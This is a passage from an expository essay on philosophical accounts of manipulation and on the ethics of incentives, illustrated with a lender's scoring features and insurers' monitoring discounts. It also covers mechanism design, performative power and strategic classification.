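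Manipulation also seems possible when nobody's state of mind is faulty. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. She may be right to believe him and to be alarmed. In another of Cohen's examples, a beggar watches a family and asks the father for money only once they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates. The father gives, which fits his values, but Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him.

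The beggar and the lender who messages late at night both make an honest request at a carefully chosen moment. But the father, among the chocolates, is more vividly aware than usual of a reason he already accepts, while the borrower, at that hour, is worse than usual at weighing the reasons she has. Noggle counts tempting someone as manipulation if the tempter is trying to make her most want the option she herself considers worse. Someone who agrees with him could call the beggar merely shrewd and still object to the lender's timing.

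### Pressure

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a different kind of case, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but she agrees because she is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with him. The doctor hasn't persuaded her, but he hasn't coerced her either, since she could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden and her colleagues call such in-between cases manipulation. An assessor can ask whether a feature makes refusing unpleasant for reasons unrelated to the merits of the choice. Nagging and emotional blackmail clearly do this. The streak counter does it to a lesser degree, because a user who skips a day loses a count she spent weeks building up.

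Not all manipulation involves pressure, though. A lender that lists its most expensive loan first, because people tend to pick the first option, puts no pressure on anyone. Most writers on manipulative pressure can accept this, because they claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Nor is manipulation just a weaker form of coercion. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who teases you with a real offer of a million dollars for them. Only the threat is coercive, even though the offer may well be harder to resist.

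Incentives cause a further problem. A lender that refuses loans to people with large debts pressures them to pay off those debts. If all pressure short of coercion were manipulation, the published score would be manipulative, and so would the manager's offer of double pay. In 1978, in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation, Joel Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at some supposed weakness that will leave the other person unable to resist. The score doesn't depend on a weakness, since the prospect of a loan would motivate anyone who wanted one. The streak counter does, because the number is worth nothing in itself and the lender relies on loss aversion to make users protect it.

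### Interference with responding to reasons

Several philosophers keep the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason but drop the claim that it has to bypass reason. Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses nonrational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In the definition that Cohen discusses, the influence must be deliberate and non-coercive, and must also meet one of four conditions:

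1. The manipulator believes that the other person lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
2. He believes that she has sufficient reason, but it isn't what motivates him.
3. Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets her to act on a different one.
4. He uses a method that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music or a powerful default setting.

The second condition covers cases that the other accounts miss. Klenk, drawing on Gorin's work, describes a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about the environment. Her voters reason well, and she uses their reasoning for her own ends.

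Unfortunately, the same condition also covers the published score. The lender believes borrowers have good reason to pay off their debts, but it publishes the rule because it wants fewer defaults. By this standard, an honest baker who tells customers his bread is fresh is manipulating them if he only wants to sell it. Cohen objects that some ulterior motives matter and others don't, and that the definition provides no way to tell which. In his example, David wants Dina to go to a party because she may bring a friend he is interested in. His motive hardly matters if Dina asks him whether she should go and he truthfully mentions useful people she could meet, but it matters a good deal if he seeks her out to tell her this, knowing she is attracted to him. The fourth condition is also too broad, since it covers a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder.

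On Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with another person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Her ability to reason remains intact, and the manipulator exploits it. With the false deadline, the lender takes advantage of the borrower's good sense, because deciding quickly would be sensible if a good offer really were about to end. The published score passes this test whatever the lender's motive, because it gives borrowers a real reason to pay off their debts and lets them act on it.

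Renzo's account is stricter than Barnhill's because of the part about wrong reasons. Suppose a user opens the app every day only to save her streak, but doing so helps her keep her debts under control. On Barnhill's account, that benefit counts against calling the streak counter manipulative, but on Renzo's, the counter can still be manipulative if the lender intended it to replace her real reason for opening the app.

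All these accounts need to specify which reasons count. A tired borrower who wrongly thinks a loan is cheap is responding well to the reasons she believes she has, but badly to the reasons she actually has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach is difficult to evaluate until someone settles this question. An assessor can at least choose a standard and state it. For a lender, a sensible standard is what the borrower would decide if she were rested and fully informed.

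Some influence also seems manipulative even though it helps people respond to their reasons. In Cohen's example, Michael gives his friend Rachel excellent advice to start a master's degree, which he also plans to do. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plan and tries to sound unenthusiastic. Cohen considers this manipulative, although it is hard to see how Michael has interfered with Rachel's reasoning, since she would otherwise have rejected a good idea for a silly reason.

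### Induced mistakes

Trickery and pressure are so different that it seems odd to call both of them manipulation. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) treats this as a puzzle. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) sets out his solution, the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. In pressure, it is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgment. For example, parents who have good reasons for refusing to buy a phone may give in after a week of nagging to get a quiet evening, although they still think they should refuse.

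The assessor then asks whether a feature would still work on someone who made no mistake. A well-informed borrower with plenty of self-control might still pay off her debts to raise a published score, but she would ignore a clock she knew was false. The late-night message is harder to judge. For comparison, the lender could send the same offer to some users in the morning. Suppose that 4% of them accept, compared with 7% at night. People may have more time to read offers in the evening, so the difference wouldn't prove that anyone had made a mistake. But if all borrowers could cancel without charge the next day, and those who had accepted at night canceled much more often, this would be good evidence that tiredness had led some of them to borrow against their own judgment.

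Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always leads to a mistake. In a case he discusses, a couple are arguing about a camping trip when the parent who wants to go asks the children who wants to come, and they cheer. The other parent then agrees, correctly judging that disappointing them would be worse than going. This looks like manipulation, but agreeing was not a mistake.

Noggle's 1996 paper suggests a possible reply. It set aside cases in which someone changes another person's circumstances without working on her mind, and compared the two kinds of influence to herding cattle and riding a horse. The camping trip could be a case of herding. But Cohen answers that people call such cases manipulation too, and that the two kinds blend into each other. He also points out that Noggle has since counted some changes to people's surroundings as manipulation, which makes this reply harder for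 Noggle to use.

### A concept without sharp edges

Cohen concludes that manipulation is a *cluster concept*, which has many typical features but none that every case must share. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists ten criteria, which an assessor can put as follows:

- What kind of intention does the influencer have?
- How strong is it?
- Does he get into the other person's head?
- Does he exploit a psychological vulnerability?
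- Does he bypass or subvert her rational control?
- Does he conceal what he is doing?
- What effect does it have on her?
- Is he acting for his own sake?
- Is she a pawn in some larger plan of his?
- Is it a situation in which people would expect little influence of this kind?

The more of these features a case has, and the more strongly it has them, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. The late-night message has many of them, because the lender has worked out when the borrower is weakest, conceals this from her and acts for its own profit. The published score has hardly any, although the lender also acts for its own benefit there. The streak counter falls in between, since it exploits a vulnerability but does so openly.

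Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often too interwoven for anyone to identify manipulation by separating them. The image of operating a person like a machine connects the features of manipulation. As the features of a case change, at some point we start to see it in terms of this image.

This would explain why each of the simpler accounts fits some cases well and others badly. It also allows for schemes in which every step is reasonable. In another of Cohen's examples, Daphne leads Gabby to a certain option through two intermediate choices. She gives good arguments at each stage but never reveals which option she wants Gabby to end up choosing. A lender could do something similar with a series of increasingly large loans, each of which seems sensible after the last.

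The drawback is that two assessors could agree about every feature of the streak counter and still disagree about whether it is manipulative. But this vagueness may belong to the ordinary concept of manipulation, in which case a sharper definition would only move the disagreement to whether the definition was right. Cohen's concept also includes much harmless behavior, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, so calling something manipulation in his sense is hardly a criticism. He accepts this, and denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

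In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Barnhill recommends working out what concerns people when they call an online influence manipulative, and then asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. Users might complain that the counter makes them open an app they wish they used less. An assessor can investigate that complaint without first defining manipulation.

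### Nudges and unavoidable framing

The accounts also disagree about nudges, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend for helping people make better choices. Nudges that only give people information or make it easier to understand seem the least manipulative, although the choice of information can still be slanted. A standard example of a more doubtful nudge is a cafeteria manager putting the healthy food at eye level because people take more of whatever they see first.

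Noggle considers this manipulative because it leads customers to give weight to a dish's position, which is irrelevant to whether the dish is worth eating. Cohen replies that someone with a short lunch break who takes the salad in front of him isn't choosing badly, since nobody has time to compare every dish. Klenk agrees with Noggle that the manager is manipulating people, but disagrees that he wants their thinking to be faulty. In Klenk's view, the manager wants them to eat salad and doesn't much care how they come to choose it.

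Defenders of nudges often argue that there is no neutral alternative. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and even a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate must put one of them first. They conclude that since she can't avoid framing the choice, it isn't manipulative to pick a frame deliberately.

The example of the crowded subway car shows that this doesn't follow. The passenger couldn't avoid all contact, but he could have avoided pushing his rival out the doors. But the example doesn't show that every deliberate choice of frame is manipulative. A passenger who positions himself to bump people as gently as possible is also acting deliberately, and nobody would blame him.

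The designer's reason for picking one frame over another is therefore relevant. Noggle has proposed that nonrational persuasion is manipulative when the influencer is trying to degrade the other person's decision-making situation, and acceptable when the influencer is trying to improve it. A lender has to list its loans in some order. Putting the cheapest first helps borrowers compare them, whereas putting the most expensive first, because tired people take whatever is at the top, makes a good decision less likely. Similarly, the late-night message has to arrive at some hour, but the lender doesn't have to choose that hour by predicting when the borrower will be tired. The argument from unavoidable framing doesn't apply to the false deadline or the streak counter, because the lender could remove them.

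### Comparing the verdicts

The table shows whether each of the four designs is manipulative on each account.

| Account | Published score | False deadline | Streak counter | Late-night message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No, if users notice its pull | Yes |
| Faulty states of mind | No | Yes | If the lender wants the number to seem more important than it is | If the lender wants users to prefer what they think is the worse option |
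| Pressure | Only if every incentive counts as pressure | Yes | Yes, mildly | No |
| Gorin's four conditions | Yes, if the lender cares only about its own profit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renzo's interference with reasons | No | Yes | If the lender wants the number to replace users' real reasons | If the lender chose the hour to weaken users' judgment |
| Induced mistakes | No | Yes | If it works by getting users to act against their own judgment | If it works by getting users to borrow against their own judgment |
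| Cluster of features | Far from a typical case | Close to a typical case | Borderline | Fairly close to a typical case |

The false deadline is manipulative on every account. It gives borrowers a false belief that they can't easily check and rushes them into a decision by making them afraid of losing something they aren't about to lose. An assessor who finds a feature like this can call it manipulative without choosing a theory.

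The published score is not manipulative on most accounts. The exceptions are Gorin's second condition and the broadest version of the pressure account, which would also count the honest baker and the manager who offers double pay as manipulative. It makes more sense to narrow those two accounts than to call the score manipulative, though the score can still come with unfair terms. The verdict that it isn't manipulative depends on the lender giving its true reasons and using the rule it publishes. If the lender published one rule and applied another, borrowers would be acting on a false belief, as in the clock example.

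Most accounts classify the late-night message as manipulative, or would if the lender chose the hour because borrowers' judgment is worse then. Most of the objections disappear if the lender chose eleven at night because a particular user works evenings and usually reads her mail then. The pressure account gives no reason to object to the message in either case, but the message could still be manipulative, since most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure think there are other kinds of manipulation.

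The accounts differ most on the streak counter, and the details of its design also matter a lot. If a user turned the counter on herself to help her check her debts every day, can turn it off at any time, and is glad to have it, it is hard to find a mistake or any interference with her reasons. Gorin's fourth condition still applies, though, because loss aversion doesn't reliably track reasons. If the lender instead turned the counter on for everyone to bring them back to its loan offers, and many users keep opening the app although they think they should stop, the counter works by getting them to act against their own judgment. That makes it manipulative on Noggle's account and probably on Renzo's. On the hidden-influence account, it still isn't manipulation, because users can see exactly what is drawing them back.

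## Judging an open incentive by its purpose, its terms and the freedom to refuse

On most accounts of manipulation, the lender's published score is not manipulative, because borrowers who pay off their debts to raise it are acting on a real reason. But a designer can have good reason not to offer an incentive even if it isn't manipulative. Suppose the lender openly gave ten extra points to applicants who let it read their private messages. Applicants would understand the bargain, and those who badly needed a loan might accept it. Any complaint they had would be about what the lender asked of them and what they would lose by refusing.

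### Changing a situation and changing a mind

Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper on manipulation includes a story about a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He pretends to be on the point of suicide, and a police officer believes him, takes him to the ward and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him because an officer has made the request. The man hasn't deceived her, and she reasons correctly throughout, but she still does what she didn't want to do because he has arranged her circumstances so that her judgment makes no difference.

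The political scientist William Riker called this second kind of influence *heresthetic* and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant political tactics such as redrawing electoral districts to favor one party or amending a bill so that its supporters will reject it. These tactics can succeed even if everybody understands them.

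Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation. Anne Barnhill distinguishes changing a person's options or surroundings from changing her attitudes directly, and counts both as manipulation. Claudia Mills draws a similar line between the external and internal features of a choice, but prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for morally dubious influence on the internal ones. The disagreement matters for scoring systems because nearly every incentive changes external features. If Mills is right, the lender that gives points for private messages isn't manipulating its applicants, though the offer may be wrong for other reasons.

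The line between a change to someone's situation and a change to their mind is also hard to draw. Suppose a man tells a friend that he will drop her unless she does as he wishes. She can no longer refuse and keep the friendship, so under Mills's test this is a change to her situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. This changes Othello's beliefs but not his options, so under the same test it is a change to his mind. Yet the threat works on the friend's feelings at least as directly as the handkerchief works on Othello's. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers still have to explain what the difference is and whether it matters morally.

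An assessor therefore can't clear a design by showing that it only changed people's circumstances. The psychiatrist and the threatened friend have much the same grievance, which is that someone without the right to do so made refusing impossible or harmful for them. Whether a designer has that right depends on the incentive's purpose, its terms, and what happens to people who decline.

### Incentives as power

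*Ethics and Incentives* (Grant, 2006) argues that economists leave out most of what can go wrong with incentives. They usually treat an incentive as a trade, in which both sides expect to gain if they agree to it, and the only ethical question is whether they agreed freely. Ruth Grant, a political theorist at Duke University, treats incentives as a form of power, one of the ways some people get others to do what they want. In a CFA Institute interview, *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), she traces the idea to a class on a Greek play in which Odysseus wants a young man to trick Philoctetes out of his bow, but the young man would rather fight him for it. The class was debating whether some kinds of persuasion are worse than some kinds of coercion when a student asked why nobody offered Philoctetes an incentive.

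Bribery is Ruth Grant's simplest argument against judging incentives as a form of trade. The official and the briber both agree to the bribe and gain from it, yet we blame them both. Grant also rejects the common ranking that puts persuasion first, bargaining second and coercion last. A Cato Institute review of her 2011 book *Strings Attached* gives two of her counterexamples. A homeowner who drives out an intruder at gunpoint uses coercion legitimately, while a young man who charms a rich widow out of her money uses persuasion wrongly.

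Grant defines an incentive more narrowly than most people do, as an extra benefit offered to prompt a particular response that would otherwise be unlikely. The benefit is neither the natural result of an action nor a deserved payment for it. The reviewer complains that this excludes wages, and that Grant doesn't make clear whether an offer must have all of these features to count as an incentive. The definition is still useful for scoring systems. If an insurer charges careful drivers less because they have fewer accidents, the lower price is close to a natural result of their driving. A discount for agreeing to carry a tracking device is an incentive in Grant's sense, and she would want to know more about it.

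She judges incentives by three standards. They must have a legitimate purpose, leave people free to respond as they choose, and not damage the character of those involved. All three standards rest on the idea that the powerful should treat other people as capable of reasoning and moral choice.

### A bargain that fails on its purpose

Plea bargaining, one of Grant's main examples, fails the test of purpose even when it is voluntary. A prosecutor offers a defendant a lighter charge if he pleads guilty and gives up his right to a trial. As a trade, this seems acceptable if he can refuse, since he avoids the risk of a long sentence and the prosecutor avoids the work of a trial. But criminal courts are supposed to find out what happened and punish people as they deserve. A guilty defendant who accepts gets less punishment than he deserves, an innocent one gets punishment he doesn't deserve, and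 in either case nobody weighs the evidence at a trial.

The Cato reviewer points out that juries also acquit guilty people and convict innocent ones. This weakens Grant's argument if the question is which method makes fewer mistakes, but she claims that bargaining is the wrong kind of method in principle, because what the defendant gets depends on what each side fears from a trial. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she accepts that one overworked prosecutor can't do much about the system. She asks only that prosecutors not offer tempting bargains to defendants when the evidence of guilt isn't compelling. This is sensible advice for designers too, because an incentive does the most damage when it is strong enough to move people it was never meant for.

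A more basic objection is that "legitimate purpose" begs the question. Someone who approves of plea bargaining may believe that courts also exist to settle cases cheaply, a purpose the bargain serves well. Calling that purpose illegitimate only repeats the disagreement. Garvey (2011), in *Strings Attached*, a review with the same title as Grant's book, raises a related doubt. He finds Kant in Grant's talk of dignity, consequentialism in her talk of purposes and Aristotle in her talk of character, and wonders whether the three can fit together. Grant answers that the ethics of incentives involves many intertwined values and that no single principle can settle its questions.

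The objection is weaker when people agree on an institution's purpose before anyone proposes the incentive. Most defenders of plea bargaining accept that courts should try to convict the guilty and not the innocent, so Grant can argue from something they already believe. A private lender is a harder case because its purpose is to make a profit, an ordinary aim that doesn't justify every way of pursuing it.

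An assessor has two narrower tests that don't require a theory of legitimate purposes. The first is whether the incentive fits the purpose the designer gives its subjects. If an insurer says that it monitors drivers to make the roads safer, the discount should depend on things like speed and braking. If drivers can also earn it by agreeing to receive advertisements, the incentive doesn't fit that purpose. The second test is whether the designer should make the request at all, and it comes from Grant's discussion of payments to medical research subjects. Critics worry that a large sum may be "coercive" to a poor person, but Grant notes that nobody would say so if the payment were for filling out a questionnaire. The painful procedure is what troubles people, so they should first ask whether researchers ought to do it to anyone. The lender would have trouble with this test, because an applicant's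 private messages include what her friends told her in confidence, and it is hard to see what entitles a lender to ask for them, with or without a reward.

### Effects on character

Some offers with a good purpose fail Grant's standard of character. In one study, researchers offered children with intellectual disabilities places in a superior care facility if their parents agreed to have them infected with hepatitis. The study might have advanced medicine, and the parents could say no, but Grant objects that the offer was designed to overcome their natural wish to protect their children. She is most suspicious of incentives that get people to do something they are strongly averse to, especially if the aversion is a matter of principle. Offering an applicant points for sharing her friends' confidences is a mild example of such an incentive.

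Grant also worries more broadly that people who constantly receive rewards may come to expect them and lose whatever better motives they had. She cites evidence that offering payment for blood can make fewer people willing to give it, and that students who study for rewards tend to cheat. The Cato reviewer replies that the problem in the students' case is the cheating, not the payment. He also finds it too convenient that Grant allows schools to pay students who start with no interest in learning, on the ground that they have no good motive to lose.

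The broader worry is difficult to apply to a single scoring system. One insurer's discount is unlikely to make anybody more selfish, but a society full of such discounts might, without any one designer being responsible. An assessor can usually find out whether an incentive pays people to act against a scruple by asking them.

### Legitimacy in mechanism design

Economists have a more exact standard. *Mechanism design* is the study of rules that lead people to a result the designer wants, even though they act in their own interest and know things the designer doesn't. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes uses such as assigning medical graduates to hospitals, matching students to schools and sharing out donated goods among food banks.

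A designer who relies on what people report usually tries to meet two conditions. Suppose that t is a fact only the participant knows, such as how much she values a painting at an auction. Let u(r, t) be her benefit if she reports r when the truth is t, and let u₀(t) be her benefit if she stays out. The conditions are:

- u(t, t) ≥ u(r, t) for every possible report r
- u(t, t) ≥ u₀(t)

*Incentive compatibility* means that nobody can do better by misreporting. The *participation constraint* means that everyone does at least as well by joining as by staying out. In a *strategy-proof* mechanism, honesty is best whatever the other participants do. An example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $40 to a bidder, bidding $50 instead of $40 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and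 then she pays more than the painting is worth to her.

The first condition spares participants from having to work out clever strategies, and the second ensures that they don't lose by taking part. Li adds that participants should be able to see for themselves that honesty is their best strategy, because experiments show that they often can't. John Kagel and colleagues had people bid for virtual prizes of known value, some in the sealed-bid auction just described and others in an open auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. In theory, both kinds should end at a price equal to the second-highest value among the bidders. This happened in 76% of the open auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones. Even after 30 rounds, bidders in the sealed auctions were still making large mistakes.

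Li explains the difference with a stricter condition he calls *obvious strategy-proofness*. It requires that, whenever a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. In the open auction, a bidder for whom the prize is worth $40 and who stays in at $30 will either win at $40 or less or pay nothing. If she quits, she gets nothing for certain, so she doesn't need to think about her rivals. In the sealed auction, an honest bid may win her nothing while a higher bid might win her a bargain, so she has to compare the cases one by one.

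Simple rules also protect people from a designer who is mistaken or dishonest. The program that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals once wrongly told applicants that they could do no better than to report their true preferences. Google made a similar false claim about its first advertising auctions. Li believes that both were honest mistakes, but he also cites work by the economists Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak showing that a designer might profit from a complicated mechanism because it confuses people. Anyone assessing such a mechanism should therefore ask who gains from the participants' errors.

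These conditions still don't restrict the designer's purpose, so an auction of stolen paintings could meet all of them. They also don't specify how the designer and the participants share the gains. The participation constraint holds even if joining leaves a person exactly as well off as not joining, so it matters a great deal who decides what she would have if she didn't join.

### Two insurers with the same discount

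An insurer charges every driver 1,000 a year, then offers a price of 800 to anyone who lets it monitor her driving. A second insurer also charges 1,000, but it raises its price to 1,200 before offering monitored drivers a price of 1,000. Both advertise a saving of 200.

Alice dislikes being monitored as much as losing 150, and Beth dislikes it as much as losing 250. In both cases Alice accepts, because she saves more than 150, and Beth declines. The table shows how much better or worse off each of them is than when everyone paid 1,000.

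| | Alice accepts | Beth declines |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer | Pays 800, minds monitoring by 150: better off by 50 | Pays 1,000: no change |
| Second insurer | Pays 1,000, minds monitoring by 150: worse off by 150 | Pays 1,200: worse off by 200 |

Both offers meet the participation constraint. Alice gains 50 by accepting rather than declining with either insurer, and Beth is free to decline. Both offers are also incentive-compatible, because each driver does best by choosing the option that suits how much she minds being monitored. They differ in that the first insurer gives drivers a new option, while the second charges them for keeping one they already had.

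Meeting the participation constraint therefore doesn't amount to consent. The constraint compares joining with the alternative at the time of the offer, and the second insurer created that alternative by lowering u₀ before offering something slightly better. Alice consents to monitoring only in the sense that the man's friend consents to do what he wants after he threatens to drop her. An assessor should compare joining with the alternative people would have had if the designer had not been trying to get them to join.

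Finding that alternative takes some work, since last year's price may not be the right comparison. If repair costs have risen by a fifth, an insurer that charged 1,000 last year may need to charge 1,200 whether or not it monitors anyone. Monitoring can also raise the price for drivers who refuse it, by separating careful drivers from the rest. Suppose that half of the drivers are careful and cost the insurer 800 a year in claims, while the other half cost 1,200. A single price of 1,000 covers them all. If the insurer offers monitoring at 800 and all the careful drivers accept, those who remain cost 1,200 each, so the insurer has to raise their price to 1,200 or lose money, even though it hasn't set out to punish anyone for refusing.

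Claims records can help to distinguish these explanations. If the second insurer's monitored drivers cost it 800 a year each and its other drivers 1,200, the higher price only covers costs, but the insurer keeps an extra 200 from each monitored driver. If both groups cost 1,000, it is charging 200 for refusal itself. Even honest sorting can leave someone with a fair complaint. A careful driver who refuses monitoring to protect her privacy will pay 1,200 although she costs only 800, because the insurer can't tell her apart from the reckless drivers who also refused.

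A designer can also worsen an alternative without changing its price. The second insurer could keep charging 1,000 for an unmonitored policy but make drivers renew it by mail every month. Cass Sunstein calls such deliberate obstacles "sludge". A program that learns which prices and forms to use may create similar obstacles without anyone planning them.

### Performative power as evidence about refusal

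If Alice can easily move to an insurer that charges 1,000 without monitoring, the second insurer's price rise doesn't give it much of a hold over her. An assessor therefore needs to know how far the designer can push people before they leave. *Performative power* is a way to measure part of this. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = the maximum over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f is any change the firm could make to its algorithm, n is the number of participants, z(u) is the current data on participant u, and z_f(u) is what that data would be after the change. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E takes the average over chance. P is the largest average distance that any possible change would produce. If one new pricing rule would change drivers' yearly mileage by 40 miles on average, another by 100, and no rule by more than 100, the insurer's performative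 power over mileage is 100. Testing a single rule gives a lower bound on P, because another rule might have a larger effect.

Performative power limits what a firm can gain from steering. Compare a model that does best on old records with one that does best after people react to it. Hardt and colleagues prove that

error of the first model after release ≤ error of the second after release + 4LP

where L is the most that the error can change when the data move by one unit. The proof has three steps. P measures distance from how people behave now, so people's behavior under any two models can differ by at most 2P. This means that the first model's error after release can exceed its error on old records by at most 2LP. On those records the first model does at least as well as the second, because the designer chose it for that. And the second model's error on old records can exceed its error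 after release by at most another 2LP. If each mile of change alters the insurer's average error by at most 2 cents, steering can improve its predictions by no more than 4 × 0.02 × 100 = $8 per driver. A firm with hardly any performative power therefore has little reason to try.

The paper then uses strategic classification to explain what gives a firm this power. People will spend at most the difference between the value of being accepted and the value of their best alternative. If the applicant with 60 points has no other lender, she will raise her score by 15 points, at $20 a point, to get a loan worth $300 to her. If another lender would give her a loan worth $220 without asking her to change anything, the first lender's loan is worth only $80 more, and she will raise her score by at most 4 points to get it.

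Personalization increases this power. With a single pass mark of 75, the lender can get only people with between 60 and 75 points to raise their scores. Someone with 40 points gives up, and someone with 80 doesn't need to do anything. If the lender could set a separate mark for each applicant, it could make each of them climb 15 points. Competition reduces this power. Hardt and colleagues consider two firms that offer the same service to people who always choose the better deal. Each firm has to set the lowest pass mark at which it still breaks even, because applicants would go to its rival if it asked for more. In this model, the performative power of both firms falls to zero. If they colluded, they would regain the power of a monopoly.

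A monopoly can use its power while exactly meeting the participation constraint. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that anticipates people's reactions raises its pass mark by the full amount that people are willing to raise their scores. Some of them then give up as much to get accepted as acceptance is worth to them. They are no worse off than if they had stayed out, but they gain nothing from a service they value.

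Firms' power over their users can also be measured in practice. Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam estimated that moving an advertisement from the second position on a search page to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per showing, about 21% of the usual rate for the second position. Hardt and colleagues show that, if what one viewer sees doesn't affect another's clicks, this figure is a lower bound on the search engine's performative power over what people click. The company can therefore shift attention a good deal just by reordering a page, but this doesn't show that anyone was worse off for it. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as distinct and in need of separate arguments.

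Performative power is also an unreliable guide to whether people are free to refuse. The first insurer might have a lot of it because many drivers are happy to accept its generous offer. A lender has little power to change the behavior of an applicant who already works two jobs, but if she badly needs the loan, she isn't free to walk away. The most useful evidence is what people do when a designer makes its terms worse. If a third of the second insurer's customers leave when the price reaches 1,200, refusal was a real option for them. If nearly all of them stay and many then accept monitoring, it probably wasn't, unless they didn't know that other insurers were cheaper. An assessor can check this by looking up what other insurers would have charged the same drivers.

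### What people need to know

Consent also requires information. The second insurer's advertisement is true, because drivers save 200 by accepting a monitor. But Alice might answer differently if she knew that the insurer had just raised the price it uses to calculate the saving. She also needs to know what the device records, who will see the data, and whether a bad report can raise her price later.

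She doesn't need to understand the whole algorithm. Li describes an auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. The commission made each station an offer and then gradually lowered it, and the station could quit at any point and stay on the air. The calculations behind the offers were too complex for most stations to check, but each station could see that it should stay in until the offer fell below what its rights were worth. The stations could decide sensibly because they knew what choices they would face and what could follow from each, and because quitting always left them with what they already had. The second insurer's customers lack that last protection, however much the insurer tells them.

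Telling people something doesn't guarantee that they will understand or believe it. The medical graduates' program has since changed its algorithm, and practically everyone now does best by ranking hospitals in their true order of preference. The program prominently advises applicants to do this, but 17% of applicants in one survey said they hadn't. In an experiment with the same algorithm and real rewards, 23% of medical students who had recently been through the program misreported their preferences. A similar program for psychology students in Israel gave a lecture demonstrating that honesty was best, but some participants clearly weren't convinced. A better explanation can help. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that people bid more honestly in sealed auctions when the description emphasized the similarity to an open auction. But Li notes that few laboratory experiments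 have studied advice of this kind. A designer who relies on a notice to secure consent should therefore test whether people who have read it can say what will happen if they refuse.

These studies are about explaining rules. A further question is whether an influence still works once people know about it. An honest incentive should work better. In the Kenyan experiment on phone use, telling people how the app classified them made it easier for them to change the right habits. A false deadline should stop working once the lender admits that the offer will stay open. Pressure may work just as well after it is disclosed, and a threat has no effect until the other person knows about it.

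So disclosure doesn't always remove the objection. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that a designer who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will look for different faults from one who thinks of it as a kind of social pressure, which can be completely open. Even on the first view, it isn't clear whether the designer has to reveal the result it wants, the psychological mechanism it relies on, or how it produced the message. If the second insurer revealed all three and admitted that it raised its price to push drivers into monitoring, Alice would have no reason to feel tricked, but she would still be 150 worse off.

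Grant gives the example of a college, attended by one of her children, that added a small charge for a political donation to its tuition bill. The charge was visible and students could easily opt out, but she still thought it was awful because it implied that belonging to the college meant sharing certain political views. Her objection was to the charge's purpose, and making the bill clearer would not have addressed it.

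## Checking whether the reward tracks real improvement

People who run scoring systems often defend them by saying that the scores help the people scored. A lender might argue that its published rule gets borrowers to pay off their debts, which leaves them better off. This defense combines two claims, that people become better qualified and that they become better off, and one can be true without the other. A borrower who works overtime to clear a debt may become a safer risk but might have been happier if the lender had accepted her as she was.

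People can improve their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) cites a warning from the writer Virginia Eubanks about software that scores families for the risk of child neglect. If the software counts a family's use of food stamps and public housing against it, parents may avoid these services to keep their scores down. Their children would be no safer, and the family would lose help it needed.

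### Gaming and improvement as cause and effect

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming from improvement by what a person's response causes. The response counts as improvement only if it changes both the prediction and the *true label*, which is the fact the designer is trying to predict.

Their example is a company that screens software engineers partly by how much they have contributed to open-source projects, which anyone can help write. Applicants who find this out may start contributing more. They are improving if contributing teaches people to program, but they are gaming the screen if good engineers contribute more only because they are already good. The company's records could look the same in either case.

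To judge a whole scoring rule f, Miller and colleagues calculate

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the true label and E takes the average over the population. If 70% of a lender's applicants would have repaid a loan before they responded to its rule, and 76% would afterward, I(f) is 0.06. Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. An average can hide a lot, though. The extra 6% might come from a few people who paid off their debts while many more hid theirs. And a rule that nobody responds to has an I(f) of zero, which puts it in the gaming category although nobody has gamed anything. An assessor should therefore also find out how many people changed their features and what they did.

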